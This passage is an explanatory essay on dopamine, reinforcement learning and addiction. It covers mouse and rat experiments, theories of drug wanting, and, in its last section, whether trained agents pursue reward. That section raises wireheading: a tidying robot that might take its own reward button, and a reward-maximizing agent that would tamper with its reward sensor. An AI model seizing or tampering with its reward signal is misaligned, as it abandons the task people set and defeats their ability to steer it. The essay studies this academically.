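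Experiments on habits can seem to support stored values more directly. In the "two-step task", a person chooses left or right, which leads to a green or a yellow screen, and then makes another choice that may win a reward. Left usually leads to green and right to yellow, but one time in five it is the other way round. Suppose left leads to yellow and the person wins. A planner would choose right next, because it usually leads to yellow, while someone who repeats what worked would choose left again. People's choices in these experiments show a mix of both patterns.

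Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tested whether the repetition could come from people planning both moves in advance and then carrying them out automatically. They changed the payoffs from win-or-nothing to a range from −5 to 5, which removes the pattern that such planning would produce. People still tended to repeat what had worked, and Morris and Cushman concluded that people store values for single actions. But a policy-gradient learner would also tend to repeat a rewarded choice, because the reward would have strengthened its tendency to make that choice. The experiments are good evidence that people do more than plan, but they don't show whether people store values or only learn tendencies to act.

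### Mice learning to collect water

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) compared these two kinds of learning directly in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*. They held the heads of nine thirsty mice still and played a half-second tone. One second after the tone ended, the mice received sweetened water, regardless of what they had been doing. About one delivery in ten came without a tone.

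A sensor under each mouse recorded its body movements, and a camera recorded its licking, whiskers, nose and pupils. The researchers also measured dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens through an optical fibre. Over 800 trials, the mice collected the water increasingly quickly, partly by preparing during the delay, for example by starting to lick, and partly by reacting faster when the water came. The time a mouse took on one trial predicted how its behaviour would change on the next.

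Coddington and colleagues fitted two simple models to each mouse's behaviour. One learned the value of the tone, and the other adjusted a policy directly. Both had the same number of adjustable parameters, so neither had an advantage from extra flexibility. The policy model fitted better by an average of about 253 units of log likelihood, a measure of how probable a model makes the observed behaviour. A difference of 3 units means the behaviour is about 20 times as probable under the better model. This is strong evidence against the value model they tested, though another value model might do better.

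They then built a more detailed policy model, in which dopamine controls the step size, or how much the mouse's behavior changes after each trial. A separate performance error determines the direction of the change. This error compares how quickly the mouse reached the water with how ready it was when the water came.

The mice's early dopamine responses fit this idea better than the usual one. Mice with the largest responses to water in the first 100 trials ended up preparing the least and collecting the water most slowly. If the dopamine response were the error that drives learning, those mice should have learned the most. In the model, a large early response reflects a strong reaction to the water itself, which interferes with learning to prepare for it.

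To test causation, the researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. They stimulated five mice only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six others only on trials when they had not. The first group then licked less in advance and the second group licked more, the opposite of what we would expect if dopamine simply reinforced what an animal had just done.

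In the model, this happens because the two kinds of trial usually produce different errors. A mouse that is already licking is close to its best performance, so chance variation usually makes it slower than expected, which gives a negative error. A mouse that hasn't licked may still be a little readier than usual and reach the water sooner than expected, which gives a positive error. Suppose the error on a licking trial is −0.2 and the step size is 0.1. The tendency to lick then changes by −0.02, or by −0.04 if stimulation doubles the step size. If the extra dopamine instead added 0.5 to the error, the change would be +0.03. The stimulation therefore discouraged licking when it amplified small negative errors and encouraged it when the errors were positive.

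However, when the researchers gave four new mice longer and stronger pulses after the mice had licked in advance, the mice licked more. In a separate experiment, they paired a flash of light with stimulation for five days. The dopamine neurons learned to respond to the flash when the pulses were about five and a half times the natural response, as a value account would predict, but not when they were close to natural size. Coddington and colleagues note that such strong pulses are common in the field. Some of the apparent evidence that dopamine teaches values may therefore come from stimulating animals far more than any reward would.

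These results come from small groups of mice doing an unusually simple task. The mice had only one kind of reward and nothing to choose between, so they had little need to compare values. The experiment shows that dopamine can affect how mice learn actions without acting as a value error, but a mouse deciding between two foods might learn differently.

After training, stimulating the dopamine neurons at the tone did not make the mice lick more on that trial. This counts against the idea that dopamine produces "wanting", though Coddington and colleagues limit the finding to their task.

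### Dopamine signals for actions

Some dopamine signals seem to concern actions, regardless of reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied the tail of the striatum, the region at its rear. Mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of tones. To get water, they then had to go to the left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low.

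In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. It did not respond noticeably to the tones, or to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to turn for each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation.

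In a simple version, the agent keeps a number H for how strongly it expects an action after a sound. Each time it takes the action, the number changes as follows:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

With α at 0.5, H rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, just as the value of the sound did in the cheese example. But the 1 in this rule means that the agent took the action, whether or not there was cheese.

The researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice set off on trials where the tones favoured the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that side, although the stimulation did not affect the choice they were making at the time. Stimulation delivered with the outcome had no effect. When mice chose freely between ports, stimulating dopamine in the ventral striatum attracted them to the port paired with stimulation, but stimulating it in the tail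 did not. Mice also neither preferred nor avoided places where they received stimulation in the tail. These are good reasons to think that dopamine in the tail teaches an animal to repeat its actions without making anything more attractive.

An agent that only repeats its past actions cannot learn the task, because if it starts by turning left and right at random, it learns to expect random turns. In simulations, an actor-critic system first learned which turns brought water, and the repeating system then learned the same turns from practice. The two systems together learned faster than the actor-critic alone. The mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect on their choices early in training, but consistently disrupted them once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

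This division of labour would explain why Adams's most practised rats kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. Reward would have taught them to press, but practice would have turned pressing into a habit that didn't change when the pellets lost their value. Greenstreet and colleagues add that such a habit still reflects value indirectly, because the animal first took the action to get something. That is true of how the habit formed, but it doesn't make the habit sensitive to the outcome's current value.

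But "value-free" may be too strong a description of the region. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in their own mice. They also excluded eight mice whose signals did respond to reward, because they believed the fibres had missed the tail, and checked the fibre position in six of them. This concern applies less to the stimulation experiments, which don't depend on the signal's failure to respond to reward.

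Dopamine may also signal errors in predicting things that are neither actions nor rewards. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another before either was associated with reward. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward. A dopamine error signal therefore doesn't by itself show that an animal is learning what something is worth.

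### Is the value in the agent or in its training?

Sripada replies to Hayden and Niv by distinguishing two phases in which an agent might use a common scale of value. In the decision phase, an agent can compare the values of its options and pick the highest. In the learning phase, it uses value to decide how to change its policy. A policy-gradient agent needs no values in the decision phase, but in the learning phase it adds up the reward that followed its actions. This total can combine food with safety, and it determines the direction and size of each change to the agent's tendencies. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement learning relies on a common scale of value.

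Fox and Loewenstein made much the same point a year earlier and were more precise about how long the value lasts. They call a policy-gradient agent's value estimates "volatile" because the agent makes them to learn from one episode and does not keep them for the next. The policy is volatile in an agent that chooses by stored values.

Fox and Loewenstein also explain why this is easy to miss. In many experiments, each choice leads at once to a reward and has no further consequences, so the immediate reward equals the total and a policy learner seems to need only reward. In longer tasks, an agent that learned from immediate reward alone would generally end up with a poor policy. For example, it would never learn to sit down at the restaurant table, because sitting down brings no food.

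Sripada's argument establishes that a policy learner needs a standard to learn from, but it doesn't follow that the trained agent has values, because the finished policy may not contain that standard. A mouse that has learned to walk to a dish of cheese still walks there with its learning switched off, although no part of it is adding up rewards any more.

Sripada also argues that an optimal policy conveys information about value, because it picks out the actions with the highest expected value, but only to someone who already knows that the policy is optimal and by what standard. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is the best policy whether the prize goes to the winner or the loser, and a beginner who chooses at random plays the same way. An observer cannot tell from the weights alone whether a player is trying to win, trying to lose, or just a beginner.

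The reply is more convincing for animals, because they normally keep learning all their lives. A trained mouse's brain still evaluates each drink, and the mouse will change its behaviour if the water turns bitter. This evaluation happens inside the mouse, so it seems arbitrary to attribute it to the training and not to the animal. Even so, the mouse's current behaviour can conflict with the evaluation, as the behaviour of Adams's well-practised rats did.

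Values may also enter the decision phase at a higher level, when planning favours one option and habit another. A habit includes no estimate of value to compare with the planner's, but Sripada suggests that the brain can compare the value of relying on each system. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, people planned more when accurate choices earned more, but not in tasks where planning did not improve accuracy. This suggests that they weighed the benefits of planning against the effort it took. If so, people use values to choose between planning and habit, even when they then follow a habit that contains no values.

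### Inferred values that train stored ones

An agent's values are harder to separate from its training if one part of its brain trains another. Dopamine in the ventral striatum often rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward in a familiar place. A standard prediction error should not rise this way, because an animal that knows the route already expects the reward.

One explanation is that the brain has two estimates of value. It infers one from a model of the world, using the reward at the goal and the distance to it, and it slowly learns and stores the other. The prediction error then compares a mixture of the two with the stored estimate alone. With equal weights, the rule is:

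δ = r + γ[½V_inferred(s′) + ½V_stored(s′)] − V_stored(s)

Suppose an animal has just discovered a reward of 1 at the end of a corridor, γ is 0.9, and its stored values are all still 0. Its inferred values three steps, two steps and one step from the reward are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. As it reaches these places, the errors are about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45, so dopamine rises along the corridor. The errors also increase the stored values, and once these match the inferred ones, dopamine no longer rises along the corridor.

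In mice running along a track, the rise in dopamine faded over many sessions and returned when the rewards changed places. In rats in a maze, a reward at one location increased the rise on their next visit, even when they came by another route. A stored value for each place would not normally change along a route the rat had not just taken, but an inferred value could. The evidence for the two-part explanation comes from simulations that reproduce such results. Other theories explain the rise differently, and in some of them dopamine represents value itself.

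If the explanation is correct, the signal that trains an animal's stored values depends partly on what the animal already knows. A mouse that learned of better cheese at the end of the corridor could start revising its stored values on the way there, before tasting any.

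## What addiction shows about the separation of wanting, liking and learning

Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not anything good has happened to the person taking them. If dopamine both draws animals towards rewards and helps them learn which actions to repeat, a drug could distort either process. Researchers can also ask people with an addiction what they want and what they enjoy, and many say they want to stop.

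For most of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge point out that this doesn't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which is not strongly pleasurable, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also doesn't explain why many people get through withdrawal in a detoxification programme and then relapse months or years later.

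### Incentive-sensitization theory

Robinson and Berridge proposed a different explanation in 1993. It starts from sensitization, an increase in a drug's effect with repeated use, which is the opposite of tolerance. When rats receive repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine with gaps in between, later doses make them more active and release more dopamine than earlier ones. Some rats sensitize much more than others, depending on factors including their genes, sex and past stress. Sensitization can last for months or years after the final dose.

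If dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking", as the dopamine-depletion experiments suggested, a sensitized person should feel a stronger pull towards the drug without enjoying it more. The person learns to associate the drug with the equipment and places they usually use to take it, so these cues come to trigger the exaggerated dopamine response. "Wanting" therefore rises in bursts, when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug. It also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke.

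In Zhang and colleagues' formula, sensitization would be a lasting increase in κ, the factor that adjusts a cue's pull to the state of the body. If a cue comes just before a drug with a learned value of 0.875, and sensitization raises κ from 1 to 3, the "wanting" that the cue triggers rises to about 2.6, even though the person has learned nothing new about how good the drug is.

The theory doesn't require "liking" to fall. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the common belief that it does, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure declining as addiction developed. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. These self-reports measure conscious wanting, which may differ from the process the theory describes.

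Some critics objected that sensitization was missing in rats that could take cocaine for six or more hours a day, the animals that behaved most like people with an addiction. Later experiments found it in such rats 30 days after the cocaine stopped. Tolerance seems to hide sensitization for the first few weeks. Most people who try a drug never become addicted (for heroin, 25–40% do), and the theory is meant to explain only the minority who develop intense, persistent urges.

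### Choosing a drug without noticing it

In an experiment that Fischman described, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an intravenous injection. On one day, one button gave a very low dose of cocaine and the other gave only salt water. The dose produced no feelings of pleasure or arousal and no detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave placebo, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. They often insisted that they were trying the two equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they described as placebo, but not for a real placebo.

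Robinson and Berridge regard these results as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. But if the low dose released a little dopamine after each press, that dopamine could instead have strengthened the users' tendency to press that button, as in a policy-gradient agent. The users would then have preferred the button without feeling any pull towards it. The experiment is good evidence that people can be wrong about what they are choosing, but it doesn't show whether "wanting", a stored value or a policy produced the choice.

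### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

Parkinson's patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Some Parkinson's medicines make up for the lost dopamine by stimulating its receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on these medicines may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex.

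Other patients crave L-Dopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, and take far more than their doctors prescribe. Some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. The craving can continue, or even grow, just after a dose, so it doesn't occur only when the medicine wears off, as doctors first assumed. These patients don't necessarily like L-Dopa more than others do. In a brain-imaging study, the amount of dopamine it released correlated with how much they wanted the medicine but not with how much they liked it.

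These cases are convincing because the patients took the medicine to treat stiffness and tremor, not for pleasure, and it didn't improve their odds of winning. But they don't rule out a change in learning. A medicine that keeps stimulating dopamine receptors could mask the drop in dopamine that follows a disappointment, so a gambler would learn less from losing.

### Whether the theory covers opioids

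Most of the original evidence for incentive sensitization came from stimulants such as cocaine. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can, but the human evidence is thin. To measure dopamine release in people, researchers use a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for its receptors, so less tracer binding implies more dopamine. In one such study, 50 mg of heroin gave people with a heroin addiction a euphoric high without detectable dopamine release. A second study by the same group confirmed this, and also found no release when participants merely expected heroin.

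Robinson and Berridge reply that the participants in both studies had taken methadone, a long-acting opioid, only 24 hours earlier, so tolerance could have hidden a sensitized response. In other studies, the opioid remifentanil released dopamine in healthy people, and morphine reduced the tracer's binding by 8–9% in people who had used opioids without becoming dependent. The method is insensitive, and earlier work suggests that a 10% reduction in binding takes about a fivefold increase in dopamine. However, the opioid alfentanil increased binding in part of the striatum, which may mean that it lowered dopamine.

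The heroin result is evidence against the idea that every addictive drug acts through dopamine, but it supports the claim that dopamine isn't needed for pleasure. The morphine study also supports that claim, because participants with larger dopamine responses reported less of a high.

The theory depends more on the response to cues than on the response to the drug itself. Pictures and other reminders of opioids make users crave the drug, and brain scans show that they activate reward-related regions, including the nucleus accumbens. But these scans measure changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine. So it is reasonable to extend the psychological part of the theory to opioids, though the evidence for the part about dopamine still comes mainly from animal studies.

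### A drug that prevents the error from reaching zero

Incentive sensitization changes how strongly an animal reacts to what it has learned. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that drugs corrupt the learning itself. A fully expected reward normally leaves no prediction error. But if dopamine carries the error and a drug releases dopamine directly, the brain receives a positive error however well it had predicted the drug. With D for the extra dopamine, and with the simpler discounting used for the mouse, the rule is:

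δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The error is the usual error plus D, but never less than D. Suppose that taking the drug gives an ordinary reward of r = 1 and ends the trial, that D is 1, and that the step size α is 0.1. On the first use, the stored value is 0 and the error is 2, so the value rises by 0.2. It reaches about 1 on the seventh use. After that, the usual error is zero or negative, but the total error stays at 1, so each further use adds 0.1 to the value.

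| Number of uses | Stored value of an ordinary reward of 1 | Stored value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.34 |

The floor under the error matters more than the extra dopamine. If the drug only added 1 to the reward, the agent would learn to expect a reward of 2, and the stored value would stop there. With the floor, the agent never learns to expect the drug's dopamine, so the drug's stored value keeps rising. By the 27th use, it exceeds the stored value of an alternative that is really worth 3.

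Redish simulated an agent that chooses in proportion to such values, using a much smaller D of 0.025. As the agent gained experience with the drug, it chose the drug over other rewards more often. Higher costs reduced its drug-taking, but less than they reduced its pursuit of ordinary rewards. People who use drugs also respond only weakly to prices. In an older economic theory, an addicted person rationally chooses to continue because quitting hurts now and brings benefits later. Redish's agent, however, is irrational because it eventually gives up larger rewards for a smaller one.

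Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. He also ran a version in which dopamine became 1% less effective with every use. The values then stayed finite, and the agent behaved in much the same way.

In this model, the drug's stored value guides choice, and Redish considered it closer to "wanting" than to "liking". But the two theories differ, because a sensitized person could estimate the drug's value accurately and still overreact to it, whereas in Redish's model the estimate is wrong.

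### Testing the model with a second cue

The model makes the unusual prediction that blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin described in 1969, should not occur when the reward is a drug. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from. With a drug in place of the food, the error in Redish's model never falls below D, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

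The first test, by Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler in 2007, contradicted the model because rats showed normal blocking with cocaine. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) argued that cocaine was a poor choice. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but makes dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts of dopamine thought to carry the error.

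Researchers gave 134 rats either food or injections of nicotine. For ten days, half the rats in each condition received the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone, while the other half received the cue and the reward at separate times. For the next four days, all the rats received the reward with a second cue. The researchers then gave the rats two levers, one of which turned on the second cue for five seconds, and measured the share of each rat's presses that were on that lever. A rat that had learned nothing about the second cue should press that lever about half the time.

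| Reward | First cue had not predicted the reward | First cue had predicted the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 69% | 59% |
| Nicotine | 55% | 57% |

The rats on food showed blocking, because those that already had a good predictor learned less about the second cue. The rats on nicotine did not, but neither nicotine group pressed reliably more than half the time. Even the nicotine rats without a good predictor had apparently learned little about the second cue, so there was hardly any learning to block.

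The evidence for the model comes from the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. They made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. In eight comparable rats on food, the share fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. In a later review, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) says this is just what his model predicts for the minority of animals that overvalue the drug. But a test on seven rats could easily miss a real drop, and the researchers had no matching group of strong responders that had never learned the first cue.

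Another experiment went against the model. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then took one away and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value with every dose, but Redish concedes that the results did not fit this. He suggests that most animals take a drug to keep a steady level of it in the body, and that his model may apply only to those that become addicted. This is plausible, since only a minority of rats will put up with a great deal to get drugs, but it also makes the model harder to refute.

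*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, a 2013 modelling paper, raises the further objection that in earlier models, harm that immediately follows a drug has no effect even on a beginner. The equation above has this flaw. If the first use makes a person violently ill, so that r is −10, the error is still 1 and the drug's value still rises. In experiments, animals ignore such harm only after long use.

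The model also seems to imply that only drugs can be addictive, as *Disordered gambling*, a 2014 review, points out. Redish and colleagues developed a separate model for gambling, in which a win raises the value of a situation, but after a loss the gambler decides that it was a different situation. The stored value of the "winning" situation therefore never falls.

### Rival explanations

The rival theories blame different parts of the agent, and so they differ about when a person should stop taking the drug.

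| What drives addiction | Part held responsible | What we should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from distress | The reward: the drug really is worth more to a body in distress | Drug-taking stops once the distress has gone |
| Habit | The policy | Drug-seeking continues when the drug has lost its worth |
| Impaired control | The control over the policy | People act on urges that others resist |
| Deliberate choice under distress | The expected value of the drug, which a bad mood raises | Drug-seeking falls at once when the drug loses its worth |

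**Relief.** Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory (1974) holds that each dose causes a pleasant reaction followed by an unpleasant one, which grows with repeated use. Withdrawal can motivate drug seeking. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) describes rats that worked harder for heroin as soon as they were in withdrawal, even though the researchers had stopped supplying it. But a study of heavy cocaine users found that withdrawal was modest and short-lived, and found no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Robinson and Berridge add that relapse can follow happy events such as a promotion, and that withdrawal may work partly by making drug cues more attractive. Relief explains much drug use, but it doesn't explain relapse in people who are no longer in distress.

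Animals that have taken cocaine, amphetamine or alcohol often keep working out of habit for a reward that has lost its value, as Adams's most practised rats did. Everitt and Robbins proposed that addiction develops when such habits take over from planning. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie gave a human example. He was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so again without noticing.

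But people often need new plans to get drugs. They have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate, and a person who robs a shop to pay for heroin is not repeating a practised routine. Robinson and Berridge also object that an animal may keep working for a devalued reward because of excessive "wanting", so the usual test for habit doesn't show that habit is the cause. According to Hogarth, most studies of people have not found that drug users rely on habit more than others do, and the exceptions may have occurred because participants stopped paying attention to the task.

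Some researchers add a further stage, compulsion, in which even direct experience of harm no longer changes the habit. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2024) argues that this idea comes mainly from animal experiments and doesn't match what doctors see in patients. *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (Ersche, 2024) replies that Heinz and colleagues overlook much that addiction shares with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Hogarth argues that rats that accept electric shocks for a drug simply value it more, since the same rats also work harder for it in other tests.

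**Impaired control.** Long-term drug use can be accompanied by poor functioning of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people restrain themselves. People with an addiction also tend to discount the future steeply. Redish describes a common discounting formula, in which a reward r after a delay d is now worth r/(1 + kd). Suppose k is 1 per day, and a smoker will be offered a cigarette worth 1 in ten days. Refusing it brings a benefit worth 3 four days after that. Today the cigarette is worth 1/11, or 0.09, and the benefit is worth 3/15, or 0.20, so the smoker plans to refuse. When the day comes, the cigarette is worth 1 and the benefit is worth 3/5, or 0.6, so the smoker accepts. This reversal would not happen with a constant discount factor such as γ.

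Discounting rates help predict relapse, and people who practise imagining future rewards in detail use drugs less, though it isn't clear that the change in discounting is the reason. Hogarth notes that weak control could be a result of drug use rather than a cause. Robinson and Berridge accept that weak control matters, but argue that the main problem is an urge so strong that resisting it takes unusual control.

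Hogarth argues that people with an addiction choose drugs deliberately, because they expect a lot from them, especially when they feel bad. People with more severe dependence will pay more for drugs and choose them more often over other rewards. Their choices also change quickly when a drug's value changes. After smoking their fill or reading a health warning, smokers choose tobacco less often, as a planner would, even in tests that give no immediate reward they could learn from. In one experiment, smoking to satiety reduced tobacco choice in people who had been put in a good mood, while a bad mood worked in the opposite direction.

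This is good evidence that drug-taking is often purposeful. It is weaker evidence against incentive sensitization, because people would also pay more for a drug they "wanted" excessively. Hogarth objects that reactions to drug cues are not reliably stronger in people with more severe dependence. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Both could be true if cues have more influence on when people take drugs than on how dependent they are. Hogarth would have more trouble explaining why the cocaine users preferred a dose they couldn't detect, since they expected nothing from it.

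Robinson and Berridge agree that people with an addiction make choices and can often resist. They compare addiction to starvation, in which food dominates a person's thoughts and becomes almost irresistible. A starving person who steals bread has made a choice, but under a pressure that most people never face.

These theories may each explain different cases. Redish calls addiction a symptom rather than a disease, because a fault in any of several parts can lead someone back to a drug. One person may overvalue the drug, while another may take it out of habit or have false beliefs about its risks. If so, we can't tell which part has gone wrong just from knowing that someone is addicted.

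### Which part holds a person's real values

Even in rats, it can be hard to tell which of two rewards an animal values more. Redish describes experiments in which the number of lever presses needed to get a reward kept rising, from one to two, four, eight and eventually a thousand. Rats would press more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered such rats one lever for each, most of them reliably chose saccharin. The two tests probably engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently, and neither test is obviously the better measure of what the rat really values.

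A person's wish to stop often takes account of their health, work and family, while the craving concerns only the drug. This is a reason to think that the wish expresses their real values and the craving is a malfunction. But people can be mistaken about themselves, as the cocaine users were, and the smoker in the example above sincerely prefers to refuse the cigarette on one day and to smoke it on another. Pleasure is no better a guide to someone's values, since they can enjoy drinking as much as ever and still have good reasons to give it up.

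A malfunction also would not settle whether anyone ought to change the system. Redish, following the philosopher Jerome Wakefield, separates that question from whether the system is working as it should. The gymnast Kerri Strug vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics, and the poet Osip Mandelstam kept writing after Stalin had imprisoned him. People admire both for persisting despite harm to themselves, though the same persistence would look like a symptom of addiction if the goal had been a drug.

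In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined two people with the same addiction, one who hates the craving and one who is glad to have it. Their dopamine systems and drug-taking could be exactly alike. Many people would say that the craving is part of only the second person's values, because of what each person thinks of it. Under De Font-Reaulx's theory, we would instead discount the craving because the drug is misleading evidence about what is worth having. Addiction shows that "wanting", "liking", stored values and habits can separate in one person. To call any of them the person's real values, we need a view about what gives a desire its authority, which we cannot get from the experiments.

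## Whether reward is what a trained agent aims at

Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy a room by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press gives the robot a reward. After long training, the robot has learned how the button works and finds it within reach. It can carry on tidying or take the button and press it all day.

Researchers call the second choice wireheading, meaning that an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. The name refers to a wire in the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send electric current into parts of their own brains.

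Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what reward is to an agent that has finished learning, so they expect different things of the robot.

| What reward is to the trained agent | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Its goal | Take the button as soon as it can |
| Only the cause of its present aims | Carry on tidying, unless training happened to strengthen thoughts about reward |
| The standard that training keeps pulling its desires towards | It depends on which desires it has so far |
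| Evidence about what is worth doing | Leave the button alone, because its own presses are not evidence of anything |

### Reward as the goal

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that many experts wrongly conclude from such definitions that trained agents aim at reward, and admits that he did so himself after a PhD on the theory of the subject. The definition fairly describes training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, but the trained agent may aim at something other than reward, just as a pupil given sweets for correct sums may be working for something other than sweets.

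Some agents aim at reward because their designers wrote it into the rule the agents use to choose actions. The best-known example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, because the calculation would need infinitely many steps.

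Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare a reward agent of this general kind with a utility agent, which has a goal about the world. They score an action a as follows:

reward agent: Σ P(s|a) P(r|s) r

utility agent: Σ P(s|a) u(s)

Here s is a state the action may lead to, r is the reward the agent would then observe, and u is a fixed rule for scoring states. Suppose both agents play chess, where a win counts for 1 and a loss for −1, and each expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest. Playing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to each agent. Altering the reward sensor so that it always reads 1 is worth 1 to the reward agent but nothing to the utility agent, which scores the board and would see that it hadn't won.

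Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead, but knows of no reason to think that training produces anything like it. This seems right, because AIXI has no policy for reward to shape. It pursues reward because it is defined to do so. AIXI therefore shows that an agent could aim at reward, but not that a trained agent would.

### Desire as whatever the brain treats as a reward

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder came to a related view by studying people. In his theory, later developed with Nomy Arpaly, to desire something for its own sake is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. A reward here is anything that sets off the signal that drives learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells their example of Juan, a beginner at dancing, who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile sets off a learning signal in Juan's brain, then he desired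 the smile, or something it stands for, such as his partner's approval.

The theory improves on the simpler idea that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason. It seems odd to say that he wants the radios on, and Schroeder can deny that he does, as long as a playing radio sets off no learning signal in his brain. The mouse that walks to an empty dish with its learning switched off is much like this man, because it still has the disposition but no longer learns anything from cheese.

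On Schroeder's theory, Juan wants the smile, so in the terms we use for artificial agents, his desires are in the reward function. Schroeder does not claim that people want the reward signal itself. The theory gives no clear answer for the tidying robot. The robot desires rubbish in the bin if its reward system includes the person with the button, but it desires button presses if the system starts at the button.

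A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the argument of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person wants and has usually earned, while in learning theory it is whatever strengthens behaviour, whether or not anyone notices. Schroeder's argument that a theory of learning can tell us what desire is depends on the two being the same, and the reviewer doubts that they are. Schroeder also treats desires as lasting states. Because appetite for food comes and goes, he has to say that people want food only as a means of keeping their blood sugar and similar quantities steady, which the reviewer finds hard to believe of a hungry child reaching for a roll.

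Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Schroeder chose the wrong ones. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If desires depend on what the reward system does when the food arrives, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along, and Homer did not want the bar. By the same reasoning, many people who have never tried heroin already desire it. Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frogs' legs were among them. Pober grants that this is possible but thinks it more natural to say that she acquired a new desire at dinner.

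Pober's stronger argument is about timing. A desire has to be active before a person gets what they want, because it makes them try to get it. The brain registers a reward only when the reward arrives, but it predicts the reward earlier, as the monkeys' dopamine neurons did when a cue came before juice. Pober therefore identifies desires with what the reward system expects to be rewarding. On this view, desires belong to something like the value function rather than the reward function.

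Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because a prediction can be true or false, while a desire cannot. That objection does not seem decisive, since Homer still wanted the chocolate even though his prediction about it was false. The choice matters for their view of addiction. They partly excuse people who take drugs because of a distorted prediction of reward, but Pober counts that prediction as a desire.

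People may also lack a single reward function for such theories to refer to. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster, notes that people learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither the brain's estimates of expected value nor its representations of reward fully capture someone's values.

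### Reward as what shapes the policy

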